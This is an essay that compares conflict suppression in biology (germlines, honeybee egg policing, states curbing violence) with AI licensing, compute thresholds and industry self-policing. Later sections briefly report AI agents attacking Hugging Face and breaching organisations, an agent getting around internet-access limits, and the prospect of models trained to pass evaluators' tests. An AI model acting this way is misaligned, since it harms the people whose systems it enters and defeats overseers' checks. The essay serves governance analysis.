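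A mutant skin cell may therefore leave a million descendants without passing its mutation to any of the body's offspring. Its other genes are also in the germ cells, and they reach the next generation only through those cells. The skin cell therefore gains no lasting advantage by multiplying at the body's expense. Early sequestration also leaves less time for a selfish mutation to arise in a cell whose descendants could still become germ cells. This is why Michod's germline gene could spread in his models.

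Germ cells still compete with one another. The cells that produce sperm divide throughout a man's life, and some mutations make them divide faster. Sperm with these mutations therefore become more common as men age, even though the mutations cause developmental disorders in children.

### Starting from a single cell

Most familiar animals also begin life as one cell, which biologists call a single-cell bottleneck. This makes a body's cells nearly identical at the start and puts cheats and cooperators in separate bodies. Suppose an animal reproduces asexually, and one in ten of the cells that can found offspring carries a selfish mutation. If each offspring grows from one cell, about a tenth of them consist entirely of mutants, which have no cooperative cells to exploit, and the rest contain no mutants. If each offspring grew from a bud of 1,000 cells, nearly all would start with about 100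 mutants, which could go on exploiting the other 900 cells.

### Buss's argument and its rivals

Buss argued in 1987 that early germlines evolved to suppress competition among cell lines. On this theory, plants can do without an early germline because rigid cell walls hold their cells in place, so a selfish line cannot spread through the plant.

Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues (2016), in *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline*, object that the single-cell bottleneck already suppresses most conflict among cells, because a selfish mutation must arise and gain its advantage within one organism's lifetime. They doubt that conflict could produce an early germline except under narrow conditions. *Multicellularity in animals* suggests that cells first separated into body and germ cells because this made them more productive, and that conflict may later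 have favoured an earlier separation.

An older explanation is mutation load, the harmful mutations that offspring inherit. Every cell division risks copying errors, so cells set aside early that rarely divide pass on fewer of them, whether or not the errors are selfish. *Can Unicellular Organisms Sequester a Germline?* gives this as the reason some animals sequester germ cells early. This explanation fits eggs better than sperm, because the cells that produce sperm have divided about 30 times by puberty and 400 times by age 30.

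Radzvilavicius and colleagues modelled the mitochondria in eggs. They set a cell's fitness at 1 − *x*², where *x* is the share of its mitochondria that carry mutations, so a cell with half its mitochondria mutated loses a quarter of its fitness. Each cell division adds copying errors but also distributes the mitochondria at random, so some daughter cells receive few mutants. If copying is accurate, more divisions help by producing some eggs that are almost free of mutations. If copying is error-prone, errors accumulate too fast for this sorting to help, and early sequestration, which limits these divisions, does better. Giving the modelled organism eight tissues instead of one made an early germline less likely to spread, so a more complex body does not by itself favour one.

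*Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024) compared 129 lineages of animals, plants, fungi and algae. Lineages with early germlines had more cell types for their size, but the pattern disappeared when animals were excluded from the analysis. One group of algae also evolved an early germline but did not become similarly complex. A strict single-cell bottleneck predicted neither the number of cells nor of cell types. The results do not show whether early germlines helped animals by reducing conflict or by making development more flexible. The evidence that sequestration suppresses conflict is therefore weaker than the theoretical argument for it.

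### Plants, corals and sponges

Many organisms do not close off the germline early. Throughout life, sponges keep stem cells that can produce both body cells and germ cells. A tree forms its reproductive cells from the growing tips of its branches, so a mutation in a branch can enter its seeds. *Oak genome reveals facets of long lifespan* reports 46 such mutations in a single oak. Plants reduce the risk by limiting cell divisions in the tips that form flowers.

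Corals fall between these cases. For *Mutations in coral soma and sperm imply lifelong stem cell renewal* (2023), López-Nandam, Albright and colleagues broke branches off three colonies just before they spawned, then compared the DNA of seven branches with that of their sperm. On average, the sperm shared about 26 per cent of the mutations that had arisen in a branch since the embryo stage. They would have shared none if the germline had separated from the body cells early, and should have shared far more if any body cell could produce sperm. The researchers conclude that a common line of stem cells keeps producing both body cells and sperm.

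Selfish cell lines can arise under this arrangement, but they seem to be rare. In another coral, *Mosaic Accumulation of Somatic Genetic Variation and Estimates of Age* found no sign that selection had favoured any of the mutations. Apart from cancer, the clearest case of cheating in animals is in the sea squirt *Botryllus*, whose colonies can fuse. After fusion, some cell lines stop helping to build the body and appear only in the blood and the reproductive organs.

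Fusion combines cells descended from different founding cells. AI developers don't share a common origin either, so plants and corals, which usually grow from a single cell, are weak evidence that an industry could safely let anyone train frontier models.

### What a licence would require

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made an early and detailed proposal to require a licence for releasing a frontier model widely, and possibly for developing one. They thought licences justified only if models might cause large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. They included development because, before a model's release, thieves can steal it and its developer may already be using it internally. US law controls some other dangerous research in this way, for example by requiring laboratories that hold certain pathogens to register with the government, undergo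 security checks and accept inspections.

Developers would first need to know when the requirement applied. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with compute, the amount of calculation used in training, because models have generally improved as compute has grown. They cited an estimate that 10²⁶ operations might be more than anyone had used by 2023, but they accepted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

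An applicant for a licence might have to assess the risks before each training run and keep a register of incidents. Before release, outside experts could test whether the model would, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it.

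Controlling access to chips and cloud computing could make the restriction physical. A developer that cannot buy or rent enough chips cannot train a frontier model, much as body cells stay out of the germline because they cannot make eggs. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* that a full US system for licensing AI hardware, training and release would almost certainly need new legislation. The US government already used export licences to limit China's access to advanced chips. In theory, the president could also have used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to direct chips to companies that met safety conditions, but LawAI thought this unlikely.

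A regulator could also revoke a licence, as financial regulators can with banks. Revocation comes closest to what sequestration does to a selfish body cell. A company that rushed out an unsafe model might keep the revenue but could not spend it on training the next frontier model.

The comparison is weaker on motives, because a skin cell's genes survive through the germ cells, whereas an unlicensed company gains nothing when a licensed one succeeds. The unlicensed company therefore has a strong reason to look for a way around the rule. Competition would also continue among the licensed companies, as it does among the cells that make sperm. The licensed companies would probably include those with the most to gain from speed, so their restraint would depend on the licence conditions. Müller and colleagues' call for central control over the copying of AI systems would go further, because it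 would restrict the licensed companies' models too.

### Laws that use compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act, all in force in late 2026, each impose duties that depend on a compute threshold.

| Law | Threshold in operations | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
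| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report when releasing a model and report critical safety incidents; companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks |
| AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and maintain a system for responding to safety incidents |

Under these laws, a developer that crosses a threshold takes on duties, but it does not need a licence from a regulator to begin training. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise relies on disclosure and reporting. These laws may make developers more careful, but unlike germline sequestration, they do not exclude anyone in advance.

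### How a threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train takes about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is below every threshold in the table.

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of five to 14 months. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

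| Estimate | Improvement per year | Operations needed after three years, starting from 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slowest | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, fastest | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10²³ |

Even at the slowest rate, the compute needed to train the model would fall well below the thresholds in California and South Korea within three years. Training would also become harder to detect, because a cloud provider could more easily mistake a smaller run for ordinary business. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 chips, while one of 3.7 × 10²⁴ would need about 1,200.

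Training compute also doesn't measure what a model gains from the compute it uses while answering questions. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1 models, which perform better when they have more computing time to work through a problem. The small version, o1-mini, almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Even training compute is hard to count, because lawmakers have to decide whether to include, for instance, failed runs or the compute used to generate training data.

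A regulator could update the threshold, but whether to raise or lower it depends on the threshold's purpose. To keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability, the regulator would have to lower it as efficiency improved, which would bring in more and more small developers. To cover only the most advanced models, the regulator would have to raise it as the leading companies used more compute.

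### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the rules depend on the company. In their sample wording, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology and is easier for lawmakers to follow.

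Some risks also come from how a company works rather than from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Rules for the whole company could cover such failures without having to define when an updated model becomes a new one.

A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers. They accept that if dangerous abilities spread to companies far below the spending limit, rules for large developers might be inadequate, though still necessary. They have no good answer for how to regulate the rest.

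Like germline sequestration, this approach singles out some members of the group, but it gives them extra duties and leaves everyone else free to train models. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say how strict the duties should be. A law could use their spending test to decide which companies need a licence, or only which must publish information. SB 53 already combines the two approaches, because its strictest duties depend on both the compute used to train a model and the developer's revenue.

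### Copies outside the licensed line

A mutant skin cell cannot pass its mutation to the next generation, but an unlicensed developer can build on a licensed developer's model. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and train it further. Weights can also become public without the company's consent. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

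A developer can distil a stronger model even without its weights, by collecting the model's answers and training its own model to imitate them. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA in this way with answers from an OpenAI model. Anderljung and colleagues note that the result did not match the larger model. The technique has since become more useful. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, along with smaller models trained on R1's answers.

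Neither route needs nearly as much compute as the original training run, so the new developer can stay below a threshold that the first one crossed. The selfish cell lines in *Botryllus* similarly reproduce from a body that other cells maintain. Revoking a developer's licence does not solve the problem, because the regulator cannot recall the copies.

A licence could forbid developers from releasing a model's weights until they had shown that release was safe. US export rules offer little help, because they generally exempt software that anyone can obtain freely. A ban would have drawbacks, since open models make AI cheaper and let outside researchers study it. It also wouldn't stop rivals from developing similar models independently. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had trained a model that outperformed it.

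Licences are therefore more likely to delay the spread of a dangerous ability than to prevent it. The delay could still be worthwhile if governments and companies used it to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Whether licences protect incumbents

Large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than new ones. They also know more than most regulators, which gives them influence over the standards. Several people who wrote the 2023 licensing proposal worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although their employers did not necessarily agree with it. The paper warns that regulation can strengthen incumbents and suggests subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

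A high threshold is a stronger reply. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 20 per cent of the budget of a developer that spends $100 million, but only 2 per cent for one that spends $1 billion, which is Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. If the rules begin there, small companies pay nothing, and those that reach the threshold pay little compared with what they spend on training.

The regulator's discretion would still be an obstacle for growing companies. They would have to seek approval under standards that established rivals may have helped write, and a long wait could harm them more than the fee. Clear criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce this problem.

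A fixed number of licences would further entrench existing developers. An animal can close its germline for life because each of its offspring will form a new one. An industry has no such regular restart, so if a regulator closed the list of licensed developers early, the companies on it would keep their advantage and the industry would miss out on approaches that new entrants might have tried.

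## Policing by equals, from insect workers to AI companies

In a honeybee colony, any worker that finds an egg laid by another worker may eat it, so policing falls to the same bees that could cheat rather than to specialists. AI companies could restrain one another in a similar way only if they could detect a rival's breach and take away what the rival gained from it. By the autumn of 2026, they had taken some steps towards detecting breaches but almost none towards penalising them.

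### Egg-eating in honeybees

Workers' eggs produce only males and compete with the queen's eggs to be reared. On Frank's scale, a worker's relatedness is 1 to her own sons, 1/2 to the queen's sons, and 1/4 + 1/(2*n*) to other workers' sons, where *n* is the effective number of males the queen mated with. If the queen mated once, other workers' sons are closer relatives (3/4) than the queen's. But a honeybee queen mates with about ten males, which lowers a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons to 0.3. Each worker would still gain by laying eggs herself, but she also gains by eating other workers' eggs but not the queen's.

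Few workers try to lay eggs, and few of their eggs survive. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compiled studies in which about seven in 10,000 workers had active ovaries when the colony had a queen. Workers laid an estimated 7 per cent of the male eggs, but only 37 of 28,980 adult males (0.13 per cent) were workers' sons. In 24-hour trials, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs survived, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs. Egg-eating is effective, but it may not be very accurate, since more than half of the queen's eggs also disappeared. In other trials that lasted three days, however, about 80 per cent of queen-laid eggs survived.

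Kinship alone would not produce this much restraint. *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (Ratnieks and Wenseleers, 2008) gives the share of workers that should lay eggs in a large colony without policing as (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the relatedness among workers. In honeybees *r* is about 0.3, so 54 per cent should lay. When a colony loses its queen, policing stops and the workers rear a last batch of males before the colony dies. Close to 40 per cent of the workers then lay eggs.

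### Policing compared with kinship

Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. They measured how effective policing was by how much less often worker-laid eggs survived than queen-laid ones. Five of the ten species illustrate the range of effectiveness.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, with a queen | Workers with active ovaries, without a queen |
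|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1% | 30% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 3% | 12% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94% | 8% | 8% |
| *Polistes chinensis*, a paper wasp | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |

Across all ten species, fewer workers had active ovaries where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). Egg-laying increased with relatedness (0.82), the opposite of what kinship alone would predict. In colonies without a queen, where nobody polices, egg-laying decreased with relatedness (−0.79). All three results held when the researchers allowed for the species' shared ancestry.

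Ten species is a small sample, and because policing tends to be more effective where relatedness is low, the effects of the two are hard to separate. The hornet helps separate them, because its workers are closely related and effectively policed, and few of them lay. The Norwegian wasp fits the pattern less well, because losing the queen did not change how many workers had active ovaries. Wenseleers and Ratnieks also limit their conclusion to modern colonies.

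Where workers' eggs rarely survive because other workers eat them, selection favours workers that put their effort into the colony instead. They do not have to foresee that their eggs will be eaten. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, call this response to policing "acquiescence". It depends on policing, although it can look like voluntary restraint.

Biologists disagree about why workers police each other. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, object that researchers had concentrated on relatedness and neglected the harm that egg-laying workers do to the colony's output. An analysis of 50 species found that relatedness had no effect on how many males were workers' sons. A later analysis of 90 species did find an effect. Workers' sons made up an average of 0.14 per cent of males where workers were more closely related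 to the queen's sons, and 14 per cent where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. But hornet workers police even though their queens usually mate only once, so relatedness cannot be the only reason. Only harm to the group's output could also be a reason for AI developers to police each other.

### How costly policing can spread among strangers

Frank's policing model, from 1995, covers groups in which selfishness reduces what everyone can share. Each member has a level of selfishness *z*, and its success is

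*w* = (*z*/*z̄*)(1 − *z̄*)

where *z̄* is the group's average selfishness. The first factor is the member's share compared with the average share, and the second is the group's output.

Suppose that five equal developers all set their selfishness, *z*, at 0.5, so each has a success of 0.5. If one raises its *z* to 0.8, the average *z* rises to 0.56. That developer's success rises to 0.63, and the success of each of the other four falls to 0.39.

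Selfishness stops paying at a level that depends on whole-group relatedness, *r*. When one member becomes slightly more selfish, the group average rises by *r* times as much. If all members start at the same *z*, the member's success changes at the rate

(1 − *r*)(1 − *z*)/*z* − *r*

The first part is the gain from a larger share, and the second is the loss from lower group output. They cancel when *z* = 1 − *r*.

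Five unrelated developers have an *r* of 1/5, so their selfishness settles at 0.8 and the group's output falls to 0.2. Each would do better if all five returned to 0.5, but a developer that cut its selfishness from 0.8 to 0.7 alone would do slightly worse.

Now suppose each member invests an amount *a* in policing. The group's average investment is the fraction of competition that policing suppresses, and each member loses a fraction *ca* of its own success, where *c* is the fraction lost per unit invested. If one of the five developers invests 0.1 and the others invest nothing, the group average is 0.02. Effective selfishness falls from 0.8 to 0.784, and output rises from 0.2 to 0.216. If *c* is 0.5, the developer loses 5 per cent of 0.216 and keeps 0.205, more than the original 0.2. If *c* is 0.9, it keeps only 0.197, less than if it had not policed. The other four keep the full 0.216 in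 both cases, which makes them second-order free riders.

For small investments, policing spreads if *r* < 1 − *c*. The five developers would police if the unit cost, *c*, were below 0.8. Close relatives with an *r* of 0.9 would police only if it were below 0.1, because they already restrain themselves and have little to gain from policing.

Policing can also increase the effort that members put into competing, since they have to get past the police. In *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (Frank 1996), selfish effort among five developers with a unit cost of 0.5 would rise from 0.8 to 8 as policing became complete, though the group would suppress nearly all of it. When Frank added a cost of competing, selfish effort stayed lower, and policing often settled at an intermediate level. An AI company might put such effort into making a dangerous model look safe to inspectors.

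### Why policing may be harder to start

In Frank's model, a member that polices others gives up a fraction of its own success. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010) point out in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* that this sacrifice is smaller when selfishness is widespread, because the group is then doing badly and its members have less to give up. When they removed this assumption, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness.

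A simplified calculation shows why. If each unit of policing costs a fixed amount *c*, the condition for a small investment in policing becomes *c* < *r*(1 − *r*). For five developers the limit falls from 0.8 to 0.16, and for twenty it is below 0.05. The limit is highest when *r* is 1/2, because near-clones have little selfishness to suppress and a member of a large group of strangers receives too little of the benefit. A fixed cost seems the more realistic assumption for AI companies, since inspecting one takes skilled staff whose pay does not fall when the industry does badly.

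El Mouden and colleagues also found that complete policing does not evolve if policing cannot undo all the harm that selfishness causes. Policing was less likely in large groups, and it was easier to maintain than to start. If the same is true of companies, a government might have to start the policing, which the companies could later maintain themselves.

In *The evolution of competition and policing*, Brandvain and Wade (2007) rebuilt Frank's model with explicit genes and found that policing and non-policing types can coexist indefinitely. New mutations can move the population towards Frank's result, but this takes roughly the square of one divided by the mutation rate, or about ten billion generations at one mutation in 100,000 copies. Companies can change their policies much faster, but a lasting mixture of companies that police and companies that don't is still plausible.

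Frank's 1996 paper also considers members with unequal resources. In one example, the unit cost of policing is 0.1, and half of the members have 7.5 per cent more resources than average while the other half have 7.5 per cent less. The richer half does twice the average amount of policing and the poorer half does none. This suggests that the richest AI companies would supply most of the inspectors and standards. However, policing in the model divides resources fairly no matter who does it, whereas a leading company might write standards that favoured itself. Worker policing in honeybees also has an unequal result, because it preserves the queen's near-monopoly on reproduction.

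### A test on Swiss cantons

In *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, Kümmerli (2011) looked for the same patterns in Switzerland's 26 cantons, which run their own police forces under a common criminal code. He measured selfishness by registered crimes per person and policing by police spending per person. In place of relatedness, he used an index of similarity that was higher in cantons with fewer people and a smaller share of foreigners.

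In 2009, Swiss cantons with more similar residents had less crime, after allowing for police spending (a correlation of −0.81), and spent less on police (−0.54). Geneva, where 39 per cent of residents were foreigners, spent about 790 francs per person on police and registered 141 crimes per 1,000 people. Appenzell Innerrhoden, where 10 per cent were foreigners, spent about 240 francs per person and registered 27 crimes per 1,000.

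The theory also predicts that policing reduces crime, but cantons that spent more on police had more crime (0.70), probably because crime leads governments to spend more. Kümmerli therefore compared changes in crime between 2005 and 2007. Crime fell by an average of 3.6 per 1,000 people in the 16 cantons that raised spending and rose by 1.8 in the six that cut it. The difference was significant only by a one-sided test (*p* = 0.038).

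Kümmerli warns that correlations cannot establish causes. His index is a weak stand-in for relatedness, because a large canton such as Geneva differs from a small rural one in many other ways. Geneva, for instance, attracts commuters and visitors, whose crimes count even though they don't live there. Police officers are also specialists paid from taxes, so the study provides little evidence about whether equals would police one another.

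### What AI companies can detect and penalise

An AI company that slows its own work is restraining itself, but it polices another company only if it, or someone acting for the group, can detect a breach and impose a loss. Insect workers do both when they eat each other's eggs, but the main AI governance arrangements of 2026 do not combine these powers.

| Arrangement | Who can detect a breach? | Who can impose a loss? |
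|---|---|---|
| Egg-eating by honeybees | Any worker that finds the egg | The same worker |
| Frontier Model Forum | Other members, from what a company chooses to share | No member directly |
| Voluntary pauses | Mainly the company itself | The company itself |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | Customers, investors or governments, if they learn of the findings |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the six companies agreed to warn one another about problems such as new ways to defeat a model's safeguards. These warnings make careful work easier, because each company no longer has to discover every problem alone. But a member that hid its own problems could still receive the others' warnings.

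The Forum could expel such a member. In another of Frank's models, cooperators expel selfish members, who then gain nothing from later rounds, and this threat can make policing worthwhile. A company expelled from the Forum would lose much less, because it would keep its customers, chips and researchers. xAI and DeepSeek, which were not among the six companies, compete without being members.

Companies can inspect a rival's released models more easily than its training. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from safety tests they had run on each other's models. This was close to mutual inspection, but the tests were voluntary, and neither company could stop the other from selling a model that did badly. Rivals also have a reason to exaggerate each other's faults. A colony loses one egg when a honeybee eats a queen's egg by mistake, but a company could lose a product because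 of a false accusation.

Shared incident reports depend on somebody noticing the incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August, so other developers could learn from the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April. Competitors discovered neither these breaches nor the attack on Hugging Face.

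### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

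In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause on other training and testing of its most capable models, and on their use with tools, until it was confident that it had better safeguards. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

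These pauses required enough sacrifice to count as real restraint, but each company decided when to stop and resume, and its pause did not bind anyone else. Meta also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

The pauses could also have been partly acquiescence. OpenAI and Anthropic both had reason to fear lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. If that fear drove the pauses, the companies might have been less cautious about a danger that outsiders were unlikely to discover. Nobody can test this on AI companies the way researchers can test it on insects, by removing the queen and counting how many workers start to lay.

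### Embedded evaluators and agreements on pace

A letter such as *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, can put pressure on developers, but it cannot inspect or penalise them. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, went further. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Two of the leading developers offered to be inspected before weaker ones did. This partly fits Frank's result about strong members, although the two companies offered to accept policing rather than to police others.

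Embedded evaluators could see training runs and internal tests that a rival company cannot. This would greatly improve detection if they had access to everything relevant and could report what they found. Companies might still try to evade them, as some insect workers evade policing. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape policing, possibly because the eggs carry chemicals like those on a queen's. Workers of the Asian honeybee *Apis florea* lay eggs in other colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Similarly, a company could train a model to do well on the evaluators' tests or move risky work to a site the evaluators do not visit.

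Detection would not settle who imposes the loss. Evaluators could warn customers or a regulator if their contracts allowed it, though their independence would depend on who paid them. The six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September also accepted outside auditors, but the accord is not legally enforceable.

An agreement on pace would need a penalty even more, because a company that secretly broke it could gain a lead while the others waited. Since competition law could prevent a joint boycott, the others' easiest response would be to speed up too. That threat might deter cheating, but carrying it out would increase the danger the agreement was meant to reduce. Honeybee policing avoids this problem because a worker that eats another worker's egg removes the cheat's gain without laying an egg of her own.

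## The state as suppressor of violence among its members

AI companies that monitor one another can still punish a cheater only by speeding up their own development too. Human societies have faced a similar problem with violence, and most now leave punishment to a state. A state is the closest human parallel to the bodies and colonies in the earlier sections, because it reduces what its members can gain by attacking each other. Historians and archaeologists have also estimated how often people killed one another in societies with and without states.

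### Hobbes's argument for a common power

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes published the classic argument in *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of the English civil wars. He starts from the premise that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger than others, but the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others, so anyone can hope to win a fight and nobody is safe. If two people want something that only one can have, they become enemies, so a farmer with good land must expect others to come and take it.

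The farmer cannot tell who will attack, so the safest course is to strike first and keep subduing people until nobody left is a threat. Even people content with what they have must do this, because some others enjoy conquest and would otherwise become too powerful to resist. A developer that cuts its safety work only because it expects its rivals to cut theirs is in much the same position.

*Leviathan* argues that everyone would be better off if they all gave up the right to attack, but that it is reasonable to give it up only if others do too. A promise is a poor guarantee because "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word," so people need a common power that all of them fear. If that power is too weak to protect them, the book allows them to go back to relying on their own strength.

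In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Others may use force, for example in self-defence, but only as far as the state permits.

### Homicide in Europe since the Middle Ages

*Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) collected about 390 estimates of European homicide rates from before national statistics. The average was 32 homicides a year per 100,000 people in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, 41 in the fifteenth, 19 in the sixteenth, 11 in the seventeenth and 3.2 in the eighteenth. By the twentieth century it was 1.4. The decline began earlier in some regions than in others.

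| Homicides a year per 100,000 people | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | No estimate | 56 (few estimates) |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 47 |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 9 |
| 1875–1899 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The decline in homicide was probably larger than the records show. In late medieval and early modern Amsterdam, perhaps only one homicide in ten brought a suspect to court, so rates based on early court records are too low.

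Better medicine has the opposite effect, because surgeons now save people who would once have died of their wounds. In seventeenth-century Castile, about 37 per cent of victims died immediately and another third within a day. But even if modern medicine could have saved two victims in three, the medieval rate of 32 would fall only to about 11. Medicine also made little difference before the late nineteenth century, by which time most of the decline had already happened.

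Many historians explain the decline with a theory that the sociologist Norbert Elias developed in the 1930s. He argued that people who could control their tempers did better as kings took control of violence from warrior nobles and trade made people depend on one another. The law also changed. In the late Middle Ages, a killer's family could often settle the matter by paying the victim's family, and many people regarded revenge as legitimate. During the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, judges took over these cases and punished the killer as a criminal.

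However, homicide did not fall first in the most coercive states. Some Italian cities had a police officer for every 145 residents and remained violent. Homicide fell earlier in England, which had small armed forces and little bureaucracy, and in the Low Countries, which never had a strong central government. Eisner concludes that the decline matches the growth of trust, and of governments that people accepted as legitimate, better than the growth of coercion.

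Homicide also rose again after about 1960, although Western states had not lost their monopoly of force. England's average annual rate rose from 0.7 per 100,000 people in 1950–1974 to 1.2 in 1975–1994. In *Modernity Strikes Back?*, Eisner suggests that changing cultural ideals of how to live may explain both the long decline and this increase.

### Violent death with and without a state

Eisner's figures don't measure violence in stateless societies, because medieval Europe already had kings and courts. The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley compared stateless societies with states in *War Before Civilization* (1996), and the psychologist Steven Pinker extended the comparison in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Our World in Data's *Data review* (2013) lists the figures they used. Keeley's estimates for stateless societies range from 20 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people in the Andaman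 Islands to 1,450 among the Kato of California in the 1840s. His estimates for states range from 30 in twentieth-century Japan to 250 in central Mexico before the Spanish conquest.

These figures combine murders with deaths in war, so they do not separate out violence among members of one group. The !Kung of the Kalahari are a more direct comparison because the same people lived first without firm state authority and then under it. Their rate fell from 42 to 29, but one small society is not enough evidence for a general rule.

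The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argued in *Pinker's List* (2013) that Pinker's archaeological sample, much of it from Keeley, exaggerated deaths in prehistoric war. Our World in Data checked the original sources, asked Pinker's critics for their evidence, and found no sign that he had selected cases to suit his argument. The sample was still a poor guide to life before farming. For example, it attributed 30 per cent of deaths among the Aché of Paraguay to warfare, but *The prehistoric psychopath*, published in Works in Progress, points out that loggers with guns inflicted most of those deaths.

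*Violence Before Agriculture*, by Thomson and Halstead, separates farmers from foragers, who live by hunting and gathering. Its estimates of violence among foragers are about a quarter of Pinker's. In *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence*, Pinker (2022) cites these results as support for his main claim.

| Population | Violent deaths a year per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| Foragers in recent times | 124 |
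| Foragers before agriculture, from skeletons | 103 |
| Small-scale farming societies in recent times | 595 |
| Early farmers without a state, from skeletons | 277 |
| The world in the 20th century | 75 |
| The world in the 21st century so far | 8 |

Thomson and Halstead call the evidence on violence among foragers "very unreliable". Only 154 of their 13,732 skeletons are more than 14,000 years old. Many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone, so they had to guess how many violent deaths left no trace. They also doubt whether foragers were more violent than people in the twentieth century, after accounting for the latter's better medical care.

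The twentieth-century figure includes the people states killed in wars and genocides. Pinker accepts that tyrannies can kill enormous numbers of people, and favours a liberal democracy just strong enough to stop its citizens killing one another.

Population size may also explain some of the difference. A village of 100 people can send 30 to fight, but a country of 100 million cannot send 30 million. Oka, Kissel and colleagues argue in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties* that this scaling explains the falling share of people who die in war better than political organisation does. The political scientist Azar Gat replies in Science News' *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time* that much of the decline in early states came from fewer murders and blood feuds.

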